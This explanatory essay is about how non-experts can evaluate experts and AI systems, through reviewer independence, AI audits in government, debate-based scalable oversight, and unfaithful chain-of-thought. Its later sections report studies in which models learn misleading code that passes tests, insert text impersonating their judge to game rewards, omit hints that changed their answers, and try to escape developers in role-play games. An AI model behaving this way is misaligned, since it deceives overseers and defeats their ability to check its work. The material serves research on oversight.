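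Independence is the easiest of these for a layperson to check. He can ask who chose the reviewers, who pays them, whether they trained with his surgeon, and what would happen to them if they found against her. Suppose an honest reviewer accepts 90% of good operations and 30% of careless ones, a discrimination of 0.6, while a captured reviewer accepts everything. If he picks a reviewer at random and half of them are captured, the discrimination is 0.3. If the penalty for rejection is 100 and acting well takes effort worth 20, the surgeon still has enough reason to be careful, and would as long as more than a third of the reviewers were honest. But if the surgeon picks the reviewer, she will pick a captured one and the discrimination falls to zero. Company boards were in much the same position as the surgeon when they chose and paid the banks that declared their sale prices fair.

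Competence is harder to judge, and Goldman's doubts about relying on credentials or on how many experts agree apply to reviewers too. But a hospital could test reviewers more easily than it could test surgeons, by slipping ten recordings with known mistakes into the pile and counting how many each reviewer finds. The salesman only has to understand the score, although he must trust whoever chose the recordings.

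To judge the reviewers' honesty, he can have them write down their opinions separately, before they hear the surgeon's story or each other's views. He can then see whether the final report leaves out a dissent. He should also ask how often each reviewer has found against a colleague. A reviewer who approves everything may work with excellent surgeons, but he can't use her approval to judge his own surgeon.

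### Who reviews the reviewers?

The salesman who needs reviewers because he can't judge the surgeon may be unable to judge the reviewers either, and so need more reviewers. The problem is very old. Kettl retells Gaus's description of a Babylonian monument on which King Hammurabi receives the command to establish just law from the sun god. The king answers to the god, but people can't always tell what the god wants. They could ask the god's representative on earth, but then they would need some way to know that the representative had understood the god correctly.

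This regress goes on forever only if each question is as hard as the one before. Only a surgeon can say whether the duct was hidden, but the salesman can check from the dates whether the three surgeons gave their opinions before they heard the official story, so the chain can end with him after one or two steps. Reviewers can also check each other, as long as they don't all have the same reason to keep quiet.

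A chain of reviewers is less reliable if the whole profession shares a mistake. Suppose that one careless operation in five involves a bad habit that every surgeon learned as a student, so no reviewer objects to it. Each reviewer also independently misses one in eight of the other careless operations. A single reviewer will then pass 30% of careless operations, and five reviewers, any of whom can object, will still pass just over 20%. If all their mistakes were independent, the five would pass only about one careless operation in 400.

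It is therefore better to add a reviewer who works differently than to add another of the same kind. In the summer of 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration warned that tomatoes were causing a salmonella outbreak, which by the end of July had infected more than 1,200 people in 42 states. Its investigators relied on what sick people remembered eating, and they couldn't find a single contaminated tomato. More interviews of this kind would probably have pointed to tomatoes again. Kettl describes how health officials in North Carolina instead used credit card receipts to compare customers of a Mexican restaurant who had fallen ill with customers who hadn't. The difference was guacamole, which contained serrano peppers. The contamination was traced to irrigation water on a farm in Mexico.

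Shared interests can also make reviewers agree. The surgeons who sit on a tribunal this year may face it next year, which gives them all a reason to be lenient. Adding a nurse or an anaesthetist, who knows much of what surgeons know but doesn't compete for their jobs, might help more than adding a fourth surgeon. A lay member might also help more than a fourth surgeon with the kind of gap that the judges noticed in Hong Kong.

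### Five experts and a proof

In November 2026, mathematics provided a test of expert review at the edge of human competence. On October 26, OpenAI had released a computer-checked proof that the pure form of quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems. The other half, which concerns the "mass gap", was still open in late November.

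A committee of five outside experts examined the result. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues accepted it but said that the earlier human work it rests on had not received proper credit.

Because a machine checked the proof, nobody has to trust five people about each step. But it still takes someone who knows the physics to compare the formal statement with the real question, and someone who knows the literature to see whose ideas the proof uses. Most of us can't do either, so we depend on the committee for both.

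The criticism about credit gives a layperson a reason to believe the rest of the verdict. Suppose that reviewers who wanted to please OpenAI would publish such a complaint one time in 20, and independent reviewers would publish it half the time. Then the complaint makes the odds that these reviewers are independent ten times higher. A reviewer might add a harmless criticism to look independent, but this one was not harmless to OpenAI, which was already in a dispute about credit for its Navier–Stokes proof. The committee's competence is harder to confirm, because very few people could check its work, and many of them presumably learned the subject from each other.

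### Inspecting an AI official

American agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, 445 of them "high-impact". In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Nicholas Caputo thinks AI could make government decisions easier to review than they are now. He compares AI with a human official who denies someone a disability benefit and writes down her reasons. Nobody can check whether those reasons led to her decision, and she may not know herself. Courts therefore review the written reasons, and officials learn to give reasons that will survive review.

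Researchers can examine the internal workings of an AI system in ways they can't examine an official's mind. Interpretability research studies which parts of a system respond to which inputs and how information moves through it. Caputo suggests that reviewers might one day find a pattern of activity associated with pretext, or confirm that a system really considered an alternative proposed by a member of the public. That would test the motivating reason itself, which judges gave up trying to do with human officials.

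He also suggests having AI systems oversee the ones that make decisions. Human overseers can only sample the millions of decisions that agencies make every year. An AI overseer could examine all of them, look for similar cases that came out differently, and pass the difficult ones to people. He says we might prefer a human reviewer, but for most of these decisions the alternative is no review.

This is a good argument for AI overseers of routine decisions, where inconsistency is easy to show to a human who then looks into it. The argument from interpretability is weaker for now. Caputo acknowledges that current techniques give limited insight into large models, that using them takes expertise, and that researchers disagree about when their findings mean anything. A woman who has lost her benefits could not read a pattern of activations herself, just as the salesman could not find a bile duct.

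In the meantime Caputo proposes "deference to audit". A court would defer to an agency that had tested its AI system against set standards of accuracy, fairness and quality, once the judge had checked that a proper audit took place. This is close to Bazelon's position, with auditors in place of scientists, and Caputo concedes that it is mostly procedure. He thinks it can avoid becoming another layer of paperwork if the cost of an audit grows more slowly than the system's complexity. If the cost grows just as fast, he says, the proposal fails.

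The political theorist Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, worries about how relying on expert reviewers affects everyone else. Technical disclosures mean little to most people, so somebody has to select, translate and simplify them. Officials often don't understand the systems they use either, and they hire experts from AI developers, often the ones that designed the tools. These experts then decide what counts as bias, which is partly a moral question, and choose how much to tell the public. Transparency was supposed to let citizens hold officials to account, but relying on experts means citizens have to hold the experts to account as well.

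Commercial secrecy makes this dependence worse. The Knight Institute's essay *Transparency's AI Problem* reports that commercial vendors or partnerships supplied the AI for nearly half of 157 uses in American federal agencies. The country's freedom-of-information law covers only records that an agency controls. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, people couldn't get the main contractor's records through requests to NASA. Caputo would let courts order vendors to show secret material to the judge and to the challengers' experts. Competent reviewers could then examine the material, but the public would have to trust their account of it.

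Pamuk would keep expert review, but she wants officials to justify the system as a whole, including its purpose, how well it serves that purpose, and who gains and loses by it. One of her examples is the algorithm that graded British school leavers in 2020, after the pandemic had cancelled their exams. In England it lowered almost 40% of teachers' predicted grades, partly by using each school's past results. Few of the students could have explained the calculation, but they could all see that it would penalize a bright pupil at a historically weak school. They protested, and the government abandoned the grades within days.

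The students were judging a standard, and they faced hardly any competence gap in doing so. They couldn't have found a coding error that gave the wrong grade to every student whose surname began with Q. A system-level justification and an expert audit therefore reveal different faults. Caputo partly agrees with Pamuk here, because he would make agencies declare the value judgements built into their systems, such as which errors they will tolerate.

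### When no human is competent

Every arrangement discussed so far includes at least a few people who can judge the agent's answer. Suppose instead that an AI system advises surgeons, and that no surgeon, auditor or committee can tell good reasons for its advice from bad ones. Only other AI systems are competent to review it.

Shared errors then become a much bigger problem. A second copy of the same system will tend to miss whatever the first one missed, and a different system may have learned from much the same data. Shared interests are also possible if one company builds both the system and its reviewer and loses money when the reviewer finds a fault. An agency could at least buy its reviewer from a rival company and pay more for each real fault the reviewer finds, and laypeople could confirm that the agency had done so.

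People could also plant known faults, as the hospital did with its recordings, but they can plant only faults that they understand. Suppose an AI reviewer finds 95 out of 100 planted faults but just 20% of the faults that no human would recognise. It will find 87.5% of all real faults if a tenth of them are of the second kind, and 57.5% if half are. An agent trying to avoid detection would shift towards the faults that humans don't recognise, and the reviewer's test score would stay at 95.

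Results can correct some of this. If patients do worse when surgeons follow the advice, the reviewer's approval was wrong, whatever its score. But nobody can wait for that evidence when decisions go wrong slowly or only once. People can still choose how much to let the system decide before anyone can check it. They don't need medical knowledge to insist that its advice not be binding, or that a hospital first try it on a few reversible procedures.

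If two AI reviewers disagree, people can tell that at least one is wrong without following either one's reasoning. They can then ask each reviewer to point out the other's mistake in steps small enough for a person to check.

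## Can a weaker judge test a stronger reasoner by questioning it?

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Few people could say which two whole numbers above 1 multiply to give 8,633, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 89 × 97 does. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras start from this difference when they ask how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

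The salesman can't check his surgeon's answer by multiplying, but he can break it into smaller claims and may be able to check some of them, even though he can't judge the whole answer.

### Catching an invented story

In the story of Susanna, which some Bibles include in the Book of Daniel, two elders accuse a married woman of meeting a lover under a tree. Daniel did not see what happened. He separates the elders and asks each which tree it was. One says a mastic and the other an oak, so the assembly sees that the accusation is false.

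Lawyers cross-examine witnesses for the same reason. The elders had agreed on a story but not on the kind of tree, and neither could hear the other's answer. The salesman could likewise question the surgeon and the nurse separately about when the duct disappeared from view.

Such questions work well for catching people who make things up, but badly for catching honest mistakes. A surgeon and a nurse who both wrongly believed the duct was hidden would tell the same story. Honest people with poor memories also contradict each other, so an evaluator who rejects every inconsistent account will reject some true ones.

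### Proof by questioning

Computer scientists have a formal version of cross-examination called the interactive proof. A powerful prover tries to convince a weak verifier of a claim, and the verifier asks questions that the prover couldn't reliably answer if the claim were false.

Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend tells him that one is red and the other green. He hides them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks her whether he did. She can always tell if the colours differ, but if they are the same she can only guess, and she will be right half the time. If her claim were false, she would pass five rounds about 3% of the time and ten rounds about 0.1% of the time. So if she keeps answering correctly, he can become almost certain that the colours differ, even though he can't see the difference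 himself.

The textbook verifier never makes a mistake. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, adapt the theory to people who question AI systems and sometimes slip up. Suppose the man misremembers whether he swapped the balls 2% of the time, and rejects his friend's claim the first time she seems to be wrong. With five rounds he accepts 90% of true claims and 3% of false ones, and the difference between these rates, his discrimination, is 0.87. It falls to 0.82 with ten rounds and 0.67 with twenty. More questions help only up to a point, because each one adds to the chance that he will reject a true claim through his own error.

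Most claims can't be tested with such a good question. Zhang and colleagues consider a conference organiser who asks an AI system for a timetable and wants to know if it has any clashes. She can pick requirements at random and use her records to check whether the timetable meets them. If the timetable violates 20 of its 200 requirements, 20 random checks will find a violation almost nine times in ten. If it violates only one, they will find it one time in ten.

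Random questioning therefore tends to catch work that is bad throughout but miss a single fatal error. The organiser would do much better with help from someone who knew where the clash was and wanted her to find it.

### Setting two systems against each other

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using a second AI system as that helper. A debate of the kind that researchers have since developed goes like this:

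1. One system answers a question, and another argues that the answer is wrong.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. When one of them attacks a particular statement, the debate moves to that statement.
4. After enough rounds, they disagree about something small enough for a person to check.
5. The person picks a winner. In training, the winner gains what the loser loses, so each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

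Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a long program. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value. The program's author traces the function step by step, and the critic objects to a step that relies on a standard library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the computer runs a different version. A person who couldn't have reviewed the program can look up which version the computer runs.

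If each round halves the part of an argument still in dispute, twenty rounds narrow a million steps to one. In theory, a judge with limited time can settle enormous problems this way if the debaters have unlimited computing power.

Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that, in tests with people in all the roles, dishonest debaters dodged questions, or made an ambiguous statement and later claimed whichever meaning suited them. For AI debaters, Barnes and Christiano propose saving a copy of the system each time it makes a statement. Its opponent may later question the copy, which doesn't know how the debate has gone since. A system that has changed its meaning will then contradict its copy. The method resembles Daniel's, who questioned the elders separately.

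### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano had no remedy for another tactic, which they call an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know the argument's conclusion is false, but neither can find the false step.

They illustrate it with a number hundreds of digits long. A quick test shows that the number has factors other than 1 and itself, but nobody can find them in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater claims that there are none below a certain size and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which. Splitting each range again only makes the argument longer.

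Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a careful judge, who could learn that searching for factors is hard. But they built similar arguments for all the physics questions they were using. The dishonest debater repeatedly picks a relevant claim that has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, and argues from it. After enough such claims, the debater usually has several plausible falsehoods to build on.

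Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them false, and the judge has time to check 20. He will find the false step 2% of the time. The honest debater can only say there is a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest debater would also say about a sound argument. If the judge accepts whatever passes his checks, his discrimination is 0.02, hardly better than guessing.

A debater could avoid the problem by making only arguments short enough to check in full. But Barnes and Christiano point out that an expert may have good reason to be 90% confident in an answer without being able to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step. The surgeon who stopped because the tissue felt wrong was in this position.

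### Making the claimant find the error

The 2025 proposal from Brown-Cohen and colleagues changes who has to locate the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into parts as before. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true, but doesn't have to say which part is false. Alice then picks a part where she thinks his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. She earns points in proportion to his error, but only if she gets its direction right. When the question is small enough, a person answers it.

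Suppose Alice claims that the long number has no factors. She divides the range up to its square root into ten parts, one of which contains a factor. Bob doesn't know which, so he gives each part a 90% chance of being free of factors. Alice doesn't know either, so she will most likely pick a part without one, and she can show only that Bob's 90% should have been 100%. If she divides that part into ten, his error shrinks to at most one percentage point. She therefore gains little from an argument whose flaw she can't find.

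The same rule can hurt an honest Alice. If her argument depends on all 100 of its steps, Bob can give each step a 99% chance of being right and still conclude that the argument probably fails. She would do better with a claim that rests on many separate pieces of evidence. Suppose 40 out of 60 studies found that a drug works. At least ten of the 40 would have to be wrong to erase the majority, so if Bob gives each study a 1% chance of being wrong, he can give the conclusion at most a 4% chance of failing.

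Brown-Cohen and colleagues call arguments of the second kind stable. They prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can win, and that an honest estimator can keep a dishonest prover from winning even when the argument isn't stable. The drawback is that the judge will reject some true claims. A long mathematical proof would do badly, even though a program like Lean's kernel could check it.

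The current version of the paper, from July 2026, corrects an error in an earlier version's definition of stability. The result applies to idealised players. The computing that the proof allows Bob also grows about eightfold with each extra part in a round, so Alice has to keep the number of parts small.

### What judges do in experiments

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people worked on difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. They did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than they did without help. Later experimenters made the test harder by having the AI argue for the wrong answer half the time.

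Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked judges to choose between two answers to questions about science-fiction stories they weren't allowed to read. Some judges questioned a single AI adviser who had read the story and had to defend one of the answers. Others read a three-round debate between two such advisers. A program confirmed which of the advisers' quotations were genuine.

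When half of the claims are true, doubling a judge's accuracy and subtracting one gives the discrimination.

| What the judge had | People's accuracy | Discrimination | AI judges' accuracy | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 60% | 0.20 | 48% | −0.04 |
| One adviser | 78% | 0.56 | 54% | 0.08 |
| A debate | 88% | 0.76 | 76% | 0.52 |

In debates, AI judges became more accurate as the advisers became more persuasive, because persuasiveness helped the adviser arguing for the right answer more than the one arguing for the wrong answer. With a single adviser, the judges became less accurate as the adviser became more persuasive. However, these judges' only disadvantage was that they hadn't seen the text, so the results may not apply to a judge who couldn't understand the evidence even after seeing it.

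Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested judges that were less capable than the models they judged, on nine sets of questions that included mathematics and coding. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on all nine. But when they could see everything the debaters saw, they did little or no better with debate than when they answered alone. When a single adviser could choose which answer to defend, judges found it equally convincing whether it chose the right one or the wrong one.

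In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested the effect of adding a critic on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged. In three of five groups of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two groups, the critic made no difference.

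The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. For instance, a critic might name an input on which a program fails, and the judge could then trace the program on that input. In the two groups where debate failed, judges checked much less after a critique and merely summarised its objections. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added no measurable benefit.

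A wide competence gap didn't prevent success. In one of the successful groups, the stronger model could solve 62.5% of the logic puzzles on its own and the judge only 12.5%. The judge needed to be able to check a specific objection, a much smaller task than solving the puzzle. With only five groups, though, this explanation is still a well-supported guess.

### People with mistaken beliefs

Those judges were AI models, but Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on ten scientific and technological topics that few of them knew well. They arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

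About 90 of these people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. They had started out swayed towards the wrong answers, but the debate raised their accuracy from 41% to 58%, and so their discrimination from −0.17 to 0.15. This is still below the 0.2 that kept the agent honest in the earlier model. Another 80 or so questioned a single adviser, and their accuracy hardly changed (51% before, 49% after).

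Voting in small groups after a debate improved accuracy. The groups were right 62.5% of the time, or 65% when confident members' votes counted for more. Discussion among members did not improve accuracy further.

Weaker AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after it read the debates, while that of a much smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72% to 48%. Panels of identical AI judges also tended to persuade each other to abandon right answers. When one judge disagreed with the rest, it gave up a right answer 26% of the time and a wrong answer only 18% of the time. Panels that mixed different models showed the opposite pattern, which is another reason to prefer reviewers who don't make the same mistakes.

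### Wider gaps

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how oversight fares as the gap widens. They had stronger models try to get past weaker ones in four games:

- a debate before a judge;
- the party game Mafia, where villagers try to identify a hidden killer;
- a search for malicious code hidden in a program;
- a role-play in which an AI system tries to escape from its developer.

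They measured general ability with ratings like those in chess, where a 400-point gap means the stronger player should win about ten games out of eleven.

At that gap, they estimated that the overseer would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% with the code and 9.4% in the role-play. These figures already assume the best number of intermediate overseers, each checking a somewhat stronger one. The rates aren't directly comparable, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time in debate, while a random player would almost never win the other games.

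In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at fooling them. Oversight by debate might therefore remain effective if people can keep improving the judge. With the malicious code, by contrast, greater capability helped the attackers more than the overseers.

These experiments used different tasks, so together they don't show how discrimination changes as the gap between judge and reasoner widens. But they suggest that discrimination depends heavily on what the judge lacks. It was 0.76 when judges lacked only a text that someone could quote to them, and 0.15 when they lacked background knowledge and half of them had started with a false belief.

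### When the agent practises on its judge

In most of these experiments, nobody had trained the debaters against the judge. Companies do train AI models on their judges' verdicts, often by having people rate answers and adjusting the model to produce more of the kind they approve. The model can then learn the judge's weaknesses.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examined ordinary training of this kind, in which the models were not instructed to deceive. On programming tasks, the models learned to write partly wrong programs that still passed the tests their evaluators had designed. Their code became harder to read and contained fewer of the errors people usually look for. In the earlier model's terms, *b* rose even though the evaluators were no less competent than before.

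Debate may slow reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems using a weaker model's verdicts. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. With no critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell. The model had learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training it did this in about 90% of its solutions.

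They then trained the same model to act as a critic too. The judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's own accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7% instead of declining. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the correct answers guided the training.

But the critic also learned tricks. In early trials with no limit on length, it won almost every debate by writing more, so the researchers capped its critiques at 50 to 150 words. Even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, it learned to quibble with them. With an even weaker judge, it invented quotations. Letting the author reply made up for much of the judge's weakness.

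AI can also persuade people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people discussed British policy questions with either an AI system or a human persuader. AI shifted their opinions by 8.2 percentage points more than ordinary people did, and it was also more persuasive than experts who had time to prepare and cash incentives. Because policy opinions can't be marked right or wrong, this measures how much people are influenced, not how well they can tell right answers from wrong ones.

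In experiments described in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI advisers became more persuasive after giving helpful answers, but human advisers didn't. The advantage of arguing for the truth was clearest among the human advisers. The effect of helpful answers is a problem for Goldman's advice to rely on track records, because an AI system that is right about easy questions may earn more trust on hard ones than it deserves.

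### Questions without an answer key

Measuring how well a judge tells correct answers from incorrect ones requires knowing which are which. Suppose a judge accepts 70% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones. Persuasive explanations might raise these rates to 85% and 55%, which makes the judge more lenient but no worse at telling the answers apart. They might instead raise only the second rate, to 70%, which leaves the judge no better than chance. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested AI judges on 84 correct and 96 incorrect answers to separate these two effects.

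Many demands for justification concern questions for which no such list exists. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, published a study in September 2026 that tries to do without one. They gave nine AI models 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly preferred answer and examined how well each model could defend its verdict. The test has four stages:

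1. The model gives a verdict and justifies it.
2. A judge model identifies the type of argument, such as an argument from consequences or from analogy. The philosopher Douglas Walton and his co-authors have drawn up standard critical questions for each type, and the judge model adapts these to the dilemma.
3. The model answers the questions.
4. Two judge models score whether its claims are reasonable to believe, whether they bear on the conclusion, and whether they give enough reason for it.

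The two judges agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed, and people settled the other cases. About 18% of the scores were failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 each failed more than half the time and together accounted for two thirds of the failures, while GPT-5.4 failed 1% of the time. The models mostly lost marks by weakening their position when questioned, and rarely contradicted themselves (about 2% of cases). Henselmans and colleagues found that the reasoning a model wrote before its verdict was slightly easier to defend than the justification it gave afterwards.

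The test can catch a defence that contradicts itself or rests on a false premise. It can't show that a verdict is right, and its designers meant it to allow good defences of opposite verdicts. A model that qualifies its view after a fair objection may also score lower than one that stubbornly refuses to, and Henselmans and colleagues admit that their scoring can't separate evasion from reasonable concession. The judges, one of which was Claude Sonnet 4.6 itself, were about as capable as most of the models they judged, so the study doesn't show what a weaker judge would notice.

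We can learn something about the salesman's case from tasks with known answers, because some of his questions have answers, such as whether the duct was hidden. A hospital could ask experienced surgeons to label 100 recordings, have patients read debates about them, and count how often the patients reached the same verdict as the surgeons. If the patients did well, that would be a good reason to trust similar debates about new recordings.

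The evidence carries over less well to subjects without definite answers. A judge can sometimes work out the answer to a mathematics problem independently, and a program either fails on a given input or doesn't. In their 2026 paper, Kenton and colleagues warn that without such a check, judges may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one. The surgeons have no definite answer to label for whether stopping was worth two weeks with a drain, though the salesman needs less help judging that question.

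The method also needs experts to label the cases, so, like planted faults, it can't test anyone on cases that no human understands. Estimates from Engels and colleagues suggest that patients would do much worse on those cases than on the ones the hospital could label.

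## Can the judgment wait until the reasons have been reconstructed?

On one view, nobody needs to be able to assess an agent's answer when the agent gives it, as long as someone can eventually reconstruct and assess the reasons. The salesman's surgeon could dictate her reasons for stopping, and the hospital could store them with the recording of the operation. Ten years later, surgeons who know more about inflamed gallbladders could use both to judge whether she was right.

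Waiting is most appealing when no living expert can follow the agent's reasoning. A hospital could act on advice from an AI system whose reasoning no surgeon understands, and count on later researchers with better tools to find out whether the advice was sound.

### What accident investigators need

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Search teams recovered the flight recorders nearly two years later, from almost 4,000 metres down. French investigators could then reconstruct the last few minutes. Ice had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot switched itself off. A co-pilot pulled the nose up and mostly kept it up, the aircraft stalled, and the crew never recognised the stall.

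Few passengers could have judged a pilot's answer about any of this, and the pilots died without giving one. The investigators could still reach conclusions, and act on them, because four conditions held:

1. Somebody had kept records at the time. The recorders ran automatically, and the crew couldn't edit them.
2. Somebody could learn from the records. Investigators spent more than a year on about four minutes of flight.
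3. Somebody was still there to answer. The airline, the manufacturer and the regulators could all change what they did.
4. There was still harm to repair or prevent. Nobody could help the 228, but better training could protect later passengers.

The surgeon's case only partly meets these conditions. She writes her own operating note, the hospital may delete the recording, and she may have retired by the time anyone reviews the case. But money can compensate a patient fairly well for two weeks with a drain, though it would do much less for one with a severed duct.

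Even excellent records are better evidence of what someone did than of why. The investigators knew how the co-pilot had moved his controls but could only offer hypotheses about his reasons. One clue was that the stall warning stopped when the measured airspeed dropped too low for the system to treat as valid, and sounded again when he lowered the nose. Lowering the nose was the right response, but it may have seemed to make things worse. He might never have been able to explain this himself.

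Accident investigators also do only part of the work of calling someone to account. Under international rules, their sole purpose is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame, and American law keeps the official board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. These rules make it easier for pilots and mechanics to speak frankly, but they leave the judging to someone else.

### Reasons that arrive late

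Waiting also gives an agent time to think of a better reason. If the surgeon stopped to catch her flight, and research over the next ten years shows that stopping early is safest in cases like her patient's, she can cite that research as her reason.

American courts have a rule for agencies that change their reasons, which comes from the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility company bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Commission, which regulates securities, was considering plans to reorganise the company. They paid a fair price and hid nothing. The Commission nevertheless made them give up the shares at cost plus 4% interest, while other holders' preferred shares became shares in the new company. The Commission said it was applying principles that courts had established for people in positions of trust.

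The Court found that no such principle covered the case. The Commission then offered a better argument, drawn from its experience of reorganisations, that managers who control the timing of a reorganisation can exploit it. The Court refused to uphold the order on that basis, because judges must assess an agency's order on the grounds the agency relied on when issuing it.

The Commission rewrote its justification, this time based on its own experience, and reached the same result. In 1947 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the decision. The Court added that an agency must state its grounds clearly, so that judges don't have to "guess at the theory underlying the agency's action".

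Courts are more lenient with legislatures and lower courts than with agencies. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, points out that courts regularly uphold legislation on grounds Congress never gave, and that an appeal court may uphold a lower court that gave the wrong reasons. According to the 1943 opinion, the difference is that an appeal court can supply a missing legal ground itself but can't supply a judgement that Congress left to the agency. A judge who invented a reason for an expert agency would be making that judgement without the agency's expertise.

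The Commission's second set of reasons may itself have been a rationalisation, since the Commission already knew which result it wanted. The rule can't prevent that, but it requires the agency itself, not just its lawyers, to adopt the new reasons openly, so that people can hold it to them in the next case.

The rule needs a statement of reasons from the time of the decision. Many AI models seem to provide one, because they write out their reasoning before they answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, found that 217 of 1,000 recent papers on this written reasoning treated it as an account of what the model was actually doing, including 14 of 35 papers on medical AI.

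### What AI models leave out of their reasons

Chen and colleagues tested these accounts in 2025, and Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, has since repeated the test on more models. It works like this:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular option, such as a note that appears to contain the answer key.
3. Pick out the cases where the model switches to the hinted option.
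4. Check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length was not a sign of candor. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, the models used hints more but admitted it less than 2% of the time.

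Young tested 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models mentioned them in 69.7% of those cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier figure. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were blunter, that his criterion was looser, and that the company may have updated the model. A second method of classifying the same responses gave an average of 82.6%. The exact rates therefore mean little, and Barez and colleagues cite a warning that such tests can overstate the problem. But every version of the test has found models leaving out something that changed their answer.

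The models also leave out some hints more often than others. They mentioned a hint 79.4% of the time when it was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, and 35.5% of the time when it was a statement that they had given the same answer before. A reader looking for misconduct would therefore find more evidence than one looking for ordinary bias.

A hospital that stored only the models' final answers would lose most of the evidence, because the models mentioned the hints far more often in their working notes. By a rough keyword count, they did so about 87.5% of the time in the notes and about 28.6% of the time in their answers to users. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

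The notes can mislead too. Barez and colleagues describe research into how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Inside the model, one process roughly looked up "something near 36 plus something near 60", while another did ordinary addition. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described carrying digits, as taught in school, and left out the lookup. In another case, a model was given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. It worked backwards from the 4 and invented an intermediate value of 0.8 to reach it.

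The *Chenery* rule guards against reasons that an agency thinks of after it has acted, which makes it awkward to apply to AI. A model can write a rationalisation before it answers, so the record can contain a reason that predates the answer but didn't produce the decision.

How much the written steps matter depends on the task and the model. A review of clinical AI, *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), describes a study in which only about a tenth of the steps individually affected the answer, and removing steps improved predictions about as often as it harmed them. Answers depend more on the written steps when problems take a lot of computation, according to work discussed in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), which makes sense if the model needs the steps as scratch paper. Answers also depend more on the written steps in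 models trained specifically to reason.

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) reports that the link between a model's reasoning and its answer is weaker when the model is less certain of the answer, and those are the cases a patient would most want somebody to reconstruct. It also found no consistent connection between the strength of that link and whether the answer was right, so a correct answer doesn't show that the reasons given with it led to it.

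Some rationalisations are easy to catch. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to two contradictory questions and write a different argument for each. Anyone can catch this by asking a question both ways round, even without knowing the subject. Models that reason at length contradict themselves this way less often, but still do.

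### Why a coherent account can be worse

Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, defend the use of models' stated reasons despite all this. (This Nguyen is not the philosopher who wrote about transparency.) They argue that holding an agent accountable means judging the explanation it offers, and that even a post hoc explanation shows which priorities a system has absorbed.

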